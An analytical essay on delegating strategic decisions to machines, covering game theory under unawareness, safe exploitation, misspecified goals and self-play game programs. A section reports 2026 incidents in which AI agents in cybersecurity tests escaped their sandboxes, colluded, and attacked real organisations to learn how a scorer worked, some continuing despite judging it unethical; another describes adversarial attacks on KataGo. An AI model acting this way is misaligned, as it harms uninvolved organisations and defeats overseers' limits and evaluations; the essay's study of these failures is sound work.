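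Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that Harsanyi's technique requires players to be aware of every possible move. In their example, player A can stop at once, so that both players get 1, or pass the decision to B. B can then go down, which gives A 2 and B 3, or across, which gives A 0 and B 2. B prefers down, so A should pass. But if A has never thought of down, A expects 0 from passing and stops. If A knows about down but thinks B is unaware of it with probability p, A expects 2(1 − p) from passing, which beats stopping only if p is below one half. So the players can miss the better outcome even when both know every move.

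When players may have different and incomplete versions of a game, an equilibrium can be defined in which each player has a separate strategy for every version he might take to be the true one. Every such game provably has at least one equilibrium of this kind. This is useful to an analyst whose own version is complete. It doesn't protect a player whose version is incomplete, because his strategy is only a best response in the game he thinks he is playing.

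Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper ordered the versions of a game from poorer to richer, so that players can discover moves as they play. Schipper (2023), in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*, shows how to work out reasonable play by repeatedly eliminating strategies that do worse than others, given what a player knows at each point. The procedure can only narrow down the moves players have already thought of.

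Players sometimes know that their list of possible moves is incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", a placeholder whose payoffs are the player's guess at what would follow. They compare it to how a chess program stops looking ahead at some point and scores the position. A country that suspects its enemy of having some unknown weapon might represent the weapon's use as a virtual move and decide to seek peace.

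The guess can be inaccurate and still useful, but it must assign different payoffs to the owner's options. Suppose the owner in the example above adds a virtual move and enters −5 against both Press and Hold. Every strategy then guarantees −5, so the placeholder doesn't help the owner choose. If the owner suspects that Press is more exposed and enters −5 against Press and 0 against Hold, the best strategy becomes always Hold, which is correct even though −5 is a poor estimate of −20.

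Poker programs deal with an easier version of the problem. To save computation, their models leave out most of the possible bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* shows how a program can recalculate its strategy when an opponent makes a bet that the model omitted. The method works because the rules of poker determine exactly what an unexpected bet does, whereas a program facing a new weapon has no such rules to calculate from.

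Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested how fixed strategies perform when the game changes without warning. They used 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and changed its payoffs in 20 ways. They also tested 10 poker strategies under 5 rule changes, such as a new ranking of hands. Some well-known prisoner's dilemma strategies held up well, while some poker strategies did worse after rule changes that looked harmless. Because one strategy's share of the wins in each pairing rises only if the other's falls, the scores show which strategies cope better than their rivals, but they would not reveal a change that hurt every strategy equally.

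### More equilibria than anyone can use

Repetition makes the problem of multiple equilibria much worse. Suppose two countries share a fishery, and every year each country either limits its catch or overfishes. If both limit their catch, each gets 3. If both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if they play only once, the only equilibrium is for both to overfish.

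If the game goes on indefinitely, both countries can keep limiting their catch under the threat that any overfishing will end the arrangement forever. This is an equilibrium as long as each country values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Overfishing every year is still an equilibrium too. If both countries are patient enough, they can also sustain a deal in which one always limits its catch and the other does so only every second year. The first then averages 1.5 and the second 4, and the first accepts this because it would get only 1 if the deal ended. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any division that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to can be an equilibrium.

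The folk theorem doesn't help a delegate choose among these outcomes. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Johanson and colleagues note, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable: if each side plays its part of a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. This isn't true in the fishery. If one country's delegate plays the favoured part in the lopsided deal while the other's expects both to limit their catch, the first year of overfishing ends the cooperation, and both get 1 from then on.

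Always overfishing guarantees a payoff of at least 1 a year against any opponent, but that is a third of what the two sides could have had. To do better, a delegate needs to know what the other side expects, which it can learn from past dealings or an explicit agreement.

### The price of exploiting an opponent

Rock-paper-scissors shows what a commander gives up when he acts on what he knows of an opponent, as Wiener's Nelson does. A win counts 1 and a loss −1. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, earns 0 on average. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 a round, because it beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

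There is a useful strategy in between, which plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third.

| Strategy | Average gain if the opponent keeps his habit | Average loss if he adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **Each move one-third** | 0 | 0 |
| **Paper two-thirds, rock one-third** | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| **Always paper** | 0.25 | 1 |

This strategy keeps two-thirds of always-paper's gain with one-third of its risk. Including rock limits the loss if the opponent switches to scissors, because rock beats scissors. Choosing at random between the other two strategies is a worse compromise, because a player has to use always-paper two-thirds of the time to earn 0.17, and can then lose 0.67.

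Johanson and colleagues developed a general method for finding such strategies, called restricted Nash response. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow his known habit with probability p and can otherwise play anything. For the opponent above, the solution is the equilibrium strategy when p is below two-thirds, the middle strategy in the table when p is 0.75, and always paper when p is above eight-ninths. They proved that no strategy that is equally or less exploitable does better against the habit than one found this way.

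Their poker experiments show why an owner might want this protection. They watched seven programs play, usually for 5 million hands each, built a model of each program, and computed a strategy to beat that model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. Against the weak program A60, the strategy designed for it won 2,170, while a near-equilibrium strategy won 93. But all six strategies designed for other programs lost to A60, one by 557. The near-equilibrium strategy did not lose to any of the seven programs.

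A player can also vary how much it risks over time. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied repeated games in which a player risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes, so that its overall average payoff never falls below the value of the game. This works only if the opponent makes mistakes that lower its own payoff even against equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 whatever the opponent does, so the player never gains anything to risk. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, observe that the player must also know the equilibrium beforehand. They relax this requirement by promising only the worst-case payoff of an approximate equilibrium strategy, a weaker guarantee but one that is achievable in larger games.

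*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that checks each strategy before using it. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action and treats a habit as real only when it differs clearly, by a statistical test, from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response, calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and uses it only if that amount is within a limit set by the user. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, a restricted response with p at 0.5 kept 46 percent of the maximum gain at 6 percent of the exploitability. A random mixture built from the same estimates exceeded the limit more than thirteenfold. The program's own strategies stayed within the limit in 36,000 test hands across three games.

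A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce this program's winnings but not its safety. This improves on methods whose safety depends on the model of the opponent being right, but the check must search the whole game, so it works only for games small enough to solve. In larger games the protection is less certain. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, recalculate only the part of the game still to come, but *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) argues that the resulting strategies can have unbounded exploitability. No check of this kind covers a move that is missing from the game it searches, so a program certified against X and Y could still lose 20 to Z.

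### Choosing from an incomplete list

Several decision rules don't require a single assignment of probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic reason for using such a rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse. Yet the choices seem sensible, because both times people pick the bet whose odds they know. The maxmin rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler allows for this preference. It considers a set of possible probability assignments, calculates each option's average payoff under the assignment least favourable to it, and picks the option with the highest result.

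Formenti argues that decisions about war and peace are harder than Ellsberg's urn because the decision-maker can't be confident that the set of probabilities being considered includes the right ones. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci addressed this problem in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). Their rule also includes probabilities outside the set, but gives them less weight the further they are from the models the decision-maker can defend. This protects against wrong probabilities for events on the list, but still leaves out any event that nobody listed.

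Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means choosing an option that is good enough rather than the best. In the Press and Hold example, the half-and-half mix averages 2.5 − 12.5q if Z occurs with probability q. An owner who needs an average of 2 can use the mix only if q is no more than 4 percent, and can't rely on Hold, which guarantees only 1 even without Z. An owner who only needs to avoid a loss can use the mix if q is no more than 20 percent, or Hold whatever q is. The owner needs to know only whether q could plausibly exceed the limit, not its exact value, but someone still has to supply the −20 used to calculate that limit.

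Keeping options open requires less knowledge. Halpern and Rêgo mention a player who delays a decision because she may learn of moves she has not yet thought of. Suppose the owner can give up 0.5 in payoff to wait until it is clear whether the opponent has Z. The table shows the guaranteed average for each course of action.

| | Opponent lacks Z | Opponent has Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Half-and-half mix** | 2.5 | −10 |
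| **Always Hold** | 1 | 0 |
| **Wait, then choose** | 2 | −0.5 |

Waiting comes close to the best result in both columns only because the delay does little harm, the owner learns about Z, and the opponent gains nothing from the extra time. In a war, the opponent often will gain from it.

Caution can also mean giving up a large payoff. Against an opponent who always plays X, an owner who always Holds gives up 3 every round. Press still earns more than Hold on average if the opponent plays Z instead of X less than about 13 percent of the time. An owner who avoids every move that might have an unknown answer will never use Press, and since almost any move might have one, he may be unwilling to make any move at all.

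In contests that are not zero-sum, following the worst-case rule can lead to the more violent move. In Schelling's example of surprise attack, the worst result of holding back is −0.5 and the worst result of attacking is 0. A delegate that compares only worst cases will attack, and if both sides use such delegates, they end up in the worse of the two equilibria.

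## What happens when the machine's goal omits part of what its owner wants?

Cautious decision rules protect an owner against surprises from opponents, but not against payoffs that omit something he cares about, as in Wiener's example of a nominal victory on points. Owners sometimes deliberately give a delegate a goal different from their own to influence rivals. More often, the goals differ because the owners overlooked something or could not measure it.

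### A firm that counts only market share

Suppose a firm divides 8 units of money between market share and reserves. If it puts s units into market share and keeps r in reserves, the firm is worth √s + √r to its owner, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The owner can measure market share every week but has no good measure of what reserves are worth, and he tells the delegate to maximise √s alone. The delegate starts with s = 2 and r = 6 and moves one unit a month from reserves to market share.

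| Month | Market share (s) | Reserves (r) | Delegate's score | Firm's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 6 | 1.41 | 3.86 |
| **1** | 3 | 5 | 1.73 | 3.97 |
| **2** | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| **3** | 5 | 3 | 2.24 | 3.97 |
| **4** | 6 | 2 | 2.45 | 3.86 |
| **5** | 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| **6** | 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

For the first two months, this delegate does exactly what a delegate with the correct goal would do, so its early success is no evidence that the owner gave it the right goal. After that, its score keeps rising while the firm's value falls, slowly at first. The largest loss comes in the last month, when the firm's value falls by 0.82 and the score rises by 0.18.

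### When an omission is certain to do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that almost any partial goal can lead a machine to sacrifice what the goal omits. They describe the world by a list of attributes. The owner wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The machine's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise its score as far as possible. If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise its score further.

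Running an omitted attribute down to its minimum can be good for the owner. If the firm's value were 2s + r, a unit of market share would always be worth two units of reserves, and the owner himself would want all 8 units in market share. The theorem therefore has two conditions. Any sufficiently large change must be either impossible or bad for the owner, which is typical when each attribute matters less to him the more of it he has. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Under these conditions, the delegate eventually pushes the owner's value below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Choosing different attributes for the goal or a different method of optimisation doesn't prevent this.

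The firm's value stops falling at 2.83 only because reserves cannot fall below zero. Suppose the firm can borrow, and each unit of debt lowers its value by one. With 8 units of debt, the delegate can put 16 units into market share, and the firm's value is 4 − 8 = −4. With 17 units of debt, the value is 5 − 17 = −12. A bank that refuses to lend more than one unit would keep the value at 2 or above without correcting the delegate's goal.

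The theorem does not establish how soon the harm begins, and it assumes that total resources are fixed. If a delegate increased the firm's money from 8 units to 20 and spent it all on market share, the firm's value would rise to 4.47. The owner would probably be pleased, although an even split would have given him 6.32. The theorem also leaves out opponents. In a real price war, a rival who noticed that the delegate ignored reserves could prolong the war until the reserves ran out, so an omission could do more harm than it would without opponents.

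### Why people manage with incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a machine's goal to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. People usually can't write one because they cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas to be delivered next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Machine designers face the same obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in a machine's reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

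Yet people delegate under incomplete contracts all the time. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. If she broke it, the employer could charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply terms that the contract left out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase.

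These restraints do not always work on people either. A garage that pays mechanics per repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs the customer doesn't need. But a mechanic may hold back for fear of losing his job or reputation, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a program.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that writing a community's norms into the machine would not solve the problem, because norms depend on context and listing them all is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment that a hospital urgently needs for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase. The machine would have to work out what the norms require in a situation its designers did not foresee, and weigh that conclusion against its score.

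### Three remedies for a partial goal

An owner can make the delegate uncertain about its goal, which gives it a reason to ask him. The off-switch game is a formal model of whether such a delegate would let its owner switch it off. Suppose the firm's delegate thinks √s and √s + √r are equally likely to be what the owner wants. Even if it never asks, it will maximise √s + ½√r and stop at s = 6.4, where the firm's value is about 3.80. That is slightly worse than at the start but much better than the 2.83 that results from spending all the reserves. If it asks at s = 4, after which the best move depends on which goal is right, the firm gets the maximum value of 4. This works because one of the two candidate goals includes reserves. A delegate that is unsure only whether to measure market share by revenue or by number of customers will still spend all the reserves.

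Limiting how far the delegate pursues its goal requires less knowledge. Any cap on s between 2 and 6 leaves the firm at least as well off as it was at the start, so the owner doesn't have to find the best point exactly. Holmström and Milgrom similarly argued in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by test scores, because rewards for scores draw effort away from things that are harder to measure, like creative problem-solving. But a fixed salary weakens the incentive to do the measurable part well. A cap also fails if the owner misjudges the starting point. If the firm already had 4 units in market share, any increase would hurt it.

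A stricter limit forbids the delegate from changing anything its goal does not mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every increase in the delegate's score then benefits the owner, provided the goal weighs the attributes it mentions as the owner would. In the example, however, all 8 units are in use, so the delegate could not change anything and the firm would miss the improvement from 3.86 to 4. It is also hard to stop a machine from changing a large number of things that nobody has listed.

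The owner can also check the results regularly and revise the goal. If he checks the firm's value every month, he sees it fall from 4.00 to 3.97 in month 3 and can reverse the last move. If he checks every quarter, he sees in month 3 that the value has risen from 3.86 to 3.97, lets the delegate continue, and finds in month 6 that it has fallen to 2.83. An owner who looks only at market share will not see a problem however often he checks.

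Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the goal can guarantee steady improvement, up to a point, under demanding assumptions. The goal must always cover the attributes that currently matter most to the owner relative to the resources they require, and the delegate must move slowly compared with the owner's checks. The delegate must also give up an omitted attribute only to gain something it can use. Without that last assumption, it might sacrifice a huge amount of reserves for a tiny increase in its score before the first check, and the owner could rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately. In theory, regularly revising the goal and also forbidding side effects leads to the best outcome the owner could have, but both are difficult in practice.

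### Agents that left the exercise

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises that their developers had meant to confine to test systems. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known security flaw and submit a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without access to the internet.

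According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions in July. They gained access to OpenAI's own research systems, to an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer assets the agents reached were solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, stored in five datasets.

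The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) that month, was that the agents wanted the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, revised this account in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

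OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. In its account, published the same day as METR's, OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack. OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motive is the best available, but it is not certain.

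The agents' written reasoning suggests that knowledge of human norms may not be enough to fill the gaps in a goal. The box-moving robot ignores the vase because nothing in its reward refers to vases. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, then joined in because it would help the other agents. Some agents refused, but those that took part knew the norm and gave it too little weight in their choices.

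OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, where agents had increasingly cheated in elaborate ways and been rewarded for it. It also blamed tasks that gave the agents no acceptable way to give up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and software it normally has in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, much of the restraint that users see comes from outside the model, as the comparison with contracts suggests.

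The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag. Claude was told that this was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In six runs, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

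The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real but continued, twice because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the match between the models' goals and what people want. The company was judging its own case and was still arranging an outside review by METR.

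### A wrong goal or a wrong description?

A delegate can do harm because its goal is wrong or because its description of the situation is wrong. One way to separate the two is to ask what would have happened if the description had been true. If Anthropic's test machines had had no internet access, Claude's actions would have harmed nobody, so the false description explains most of what happened. It does not fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that it was a real company. Their goal was at fault, so a more accurate description of their situation would not have stopped them.

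The fixes differ accordingly. Anthropic says that it should have checked every route to the internet before testing, and that Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had said which systems were off limits. OpenAI is changing its rewards to favour models that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. It is also having graders assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did.

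In practice the two faults can combine. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. That omission would have been harmless on a sealed network, just as the firm's partial goal does limited damage while the bank refuses to lend. It became dangerous because the error about internet access meant the network was not sealed.

A correct description of the situation can also hide a wrong goal. If OpenAI's agents had known that the scorer did not check how they obtained the flags, they could have cheated by submitting the ones they already had, without attacking Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. OpenAI would then have seen good scores from agents with the same faulty goal.

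## Can a machine compete well without a complete theory of the contest?

Even a delegate with the right goal has to choose well in a contest that nobody has solved. Critics have long argued that this takes judgement, and that a machine cannot learn judgement from past data. But they mean different things by judgement, and the record of game-playing programs since Samuel's counts against some of their claims and is irrelevant to others.

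### What the sceptics mean by judgement

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was alarmed at how readily they confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life. He accepted that a computer might reach correct verdicts in court, but argued that people should not give it the job because it would reach them on grounds nobody should accept. Since his objection is about who should decide, a machine's success at games cannot refute it.

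Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) make an economic argument about war in *Prediction and Judgment*. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means working out the best way to act given one's goals and values. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement, and in war both may be missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies that rely more on AI will also depend more on people.

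Suppose a program estimates an 80 percent chance that a truck is carrying soldiers rather than refugees, and the commander thinks that killing refugees is five times as bad as letting soldiers through. Firing has an expected harm of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and holding fire has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so he should hold fire. He should fire only if the chance of soldiers is above about 83 percent. A better program would give him a more accurate percentage, but he would still have to judge how much worse it is to kill refugees than to let soldiers through.

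In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that command needs abduction, which means inferring an explanation for what one sees, while machine learning relies on induction, which means projecting a pattern from past cases. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern route, and an enemy raider has waited in the north on forty voyages. Induction predicts that it will be there on the next one. If it then appears on neither route, a captain might guess that it is in dock for repairs or that the enemy has changed its plans, although no past voyage involved either. Hunter and Bowen argue that induction cannot replace abduction, and they conclude that more data will not make machines fit for command.

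Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make a similar argument about business decisions. They contrast prediction from data with human reasoning that starts from a theory of causes. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Anyone extrapolating from attempts before 1900 would have predicted failure, but the Wright brothers had a theory of what was going wrong and ran experiments to test it.

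Both arguments assume a machine that learns from records of what people have done, but many of the best game-playing programs do not learn that way.

### How a program learns by playing itself

A self-play program generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself. It usually combines a neural network with a search. The network, which is in effect a very large adjustable formula, takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search tries out continuations, mostly of the moves the network rates highly, and uses the network's estimates instead of playing every line to the end.

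Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 40 percent. The search tries A first, finds that it often leads to bad positions, and spends 800 of its 1,000 trials on B. The program will probably play B. Training then adjusts the network so that it gives B about 80 percent before any search, and moves its estimate of who was winning closer to the actual result. The next search starts from a better guess. Over millions of games, this loop can take a program from random moves to play that no human can match.

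In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. It searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a rule that its engineers had built with the help of grandmasters. Nobody could write a comparable rule for Go, a board game with far more possible moves. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned one. It began by imitating the moves of strong human players, improved by playing itself, and in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one.

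The next year AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee. AlphaZero then learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, the same way. Its designers gave it the rules and the result of each game, but no advice on strategy. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), self-play was also faster than training that started from grandmasters' games.

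These programs did more than reproduce human play. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo chose a move that it estimated a human would play about one time in ten thousand. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues from cases like this that programs rewarded for winning can discover new knowledge. For games, this is a good answer to Felin and Holweg, because a program that tries a move nobody plays and observes the result is running an experiment, even if it cannot put a theory into words.

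### Hidden cards and more players

Poker is harder to search than chess because the value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A large bet with a strong hand earns little if the player never makes one with a weak hand, because opponents learn to fold. A program that looks for the best move in one position at a time, as chess programs do, therefore gets wrong answers.

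Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of two-player no-limit hold'em and recalculated it during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Part of its success came from very large "overbets", which, as *AI Finds A Way* notes, top players did not use at the time. Each night it added to its model some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used and the model lacked. This fixed gaps in the model only after opponents had used the missing moves, and it worked because losing a few hands to an unexpected bet did little harm.

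In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but this guarantee doesn't hold at a table of six. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. Pluribus had learned by playing against itself, without using human games.

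The poker program Pluribus shows that a machine can play well even when game theory doesn't guarantee a good result. But poker's rules forbid players to team up, so Pluribus was not tested on the problem of Wiener's three dealers, who can always break up a deal by offering a better one.

### Armies in real time

In the computer game StarCraft II, players gather resources and build armies in real time on a map that they see only in part. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8 percent of ranked human players, though this did not prove that it could beat the world's best. It had far more help than AlphaZero, and started by imitating nearly a million recorded human games. Plain self-play risked going in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs, some of which existed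 only to find weaknesses in the others.

More recent work needs less of this apparatus, at least for a simpler game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in which players also command armies under imperfect information. They rewarded it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. These are clear victories, but the program still lost 26 percent of its games against one and 36 percent against the other, which would not reassure an owner who could withstand only one loss.

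Stratego is a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the methods that worked for poker require too much computation. In 2022 a DeepMind program reached expert level but fell short of the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that their program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

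Ataraxos trained for a week on 163 million games against itself, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Its designers kept it from cycling through the same strategies by allowing large changes of strategy early in training and only small ones later. They then trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos spends a little over a second sampling arrangements of those pieces that fit the game so far, playing out its candidate moves in each, and shifting its choice towards the moves that turn out best.

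Wiener thought that a machine would have to study its opponent's habits to fight as Nelson did. Ataraxos did not study Niemeijer's habits, and it guesses what his hidden pieces are from how it would have arranged and moved them itself. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for its weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt. Its victory suggests that in a contest between two sides with strictly opposed interests, enough practice can make up for knowing nothing about the opponent.

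### Diplomacy needs human data

Training a program against copies of itself works less well when a player needs allies. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and their promises are not binding. Programs that learned the game only this way became strong among their own copies but did badly alongside players who followed human customs, because they had settled into an equilibrium that people do not play.

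Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, avoided this problem by learning from people. Its designers trained its language model on messages from about 40,000 human games, kept its strategy close to what human players would do, and filtered out nonsensical or damaging messages. In 40 games against 82 people in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

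Unlike states or companies, however, the players were anonymous, so breaking a promise in one game did not harm Cicero's reputation in the next. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later studied more games between Cicero and people and found it stronger at tactics than at persuasion. Cicero negotiated well enough for this league, but its results do not show how much the negotiation contributed.

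Human data mattered in Diplomacy because the game has several equilibria, and a system cannot learn through self-play alone which one the other players expect. War and business usually resemble Diplomacy more than Stratego in this respect. An automated system used in either would need evidence of how the other side behaves, so the sceptics' worry about thin or outdated records fully applies.

### Opponents who train against the program

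Niemeijer had twenty games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, but a machine can play millions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far above human level. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against it.

The attacking programs do not play Go well, but they steer the game into unusual positions in which KataGo misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe. KataGo seldom met such positions in training because the copies of itself it played against had no reason to create them. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and it is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who took part in the research, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games.

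Retraining KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeatedly attacking and retraining it, and replacing the network's design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the old one, which suggests that the program had learned to handle particular examples but not the pattern they shared.

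KataGo plays Go better than any human, but it is still very far from a strategy that nobody can exploit. Such a strategy exists because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. This gap is the most important evidence against reading too much into machines' victories over human champions.

The attackers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, which a real enemy might not be able to do. An army can keep its software secret, but a company that buys the same pricing program as everyone else cannot. Practising against a similar system may also be enough, since the Go attack carried over to other programs. An owner should therefore pay someone to attack the system before a rival does, though a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety, as Tseng and colleagues' defences show.

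### Games without stated rules

All these programs knew, or learned from extensive practice, what the moves did and what counted as winning. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released a test that players start without being told either. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no explanation of what they do or how to finish a level. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games.

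The score measures how efficiently a system plays. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions for a level and the machine needs 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1 percent, on that level. The foundation states that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average person would score well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48 percent on the easier public games.

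The best models scored almost nothing in March, but the results on the test's semi-private games changed quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Score under standard conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **March** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
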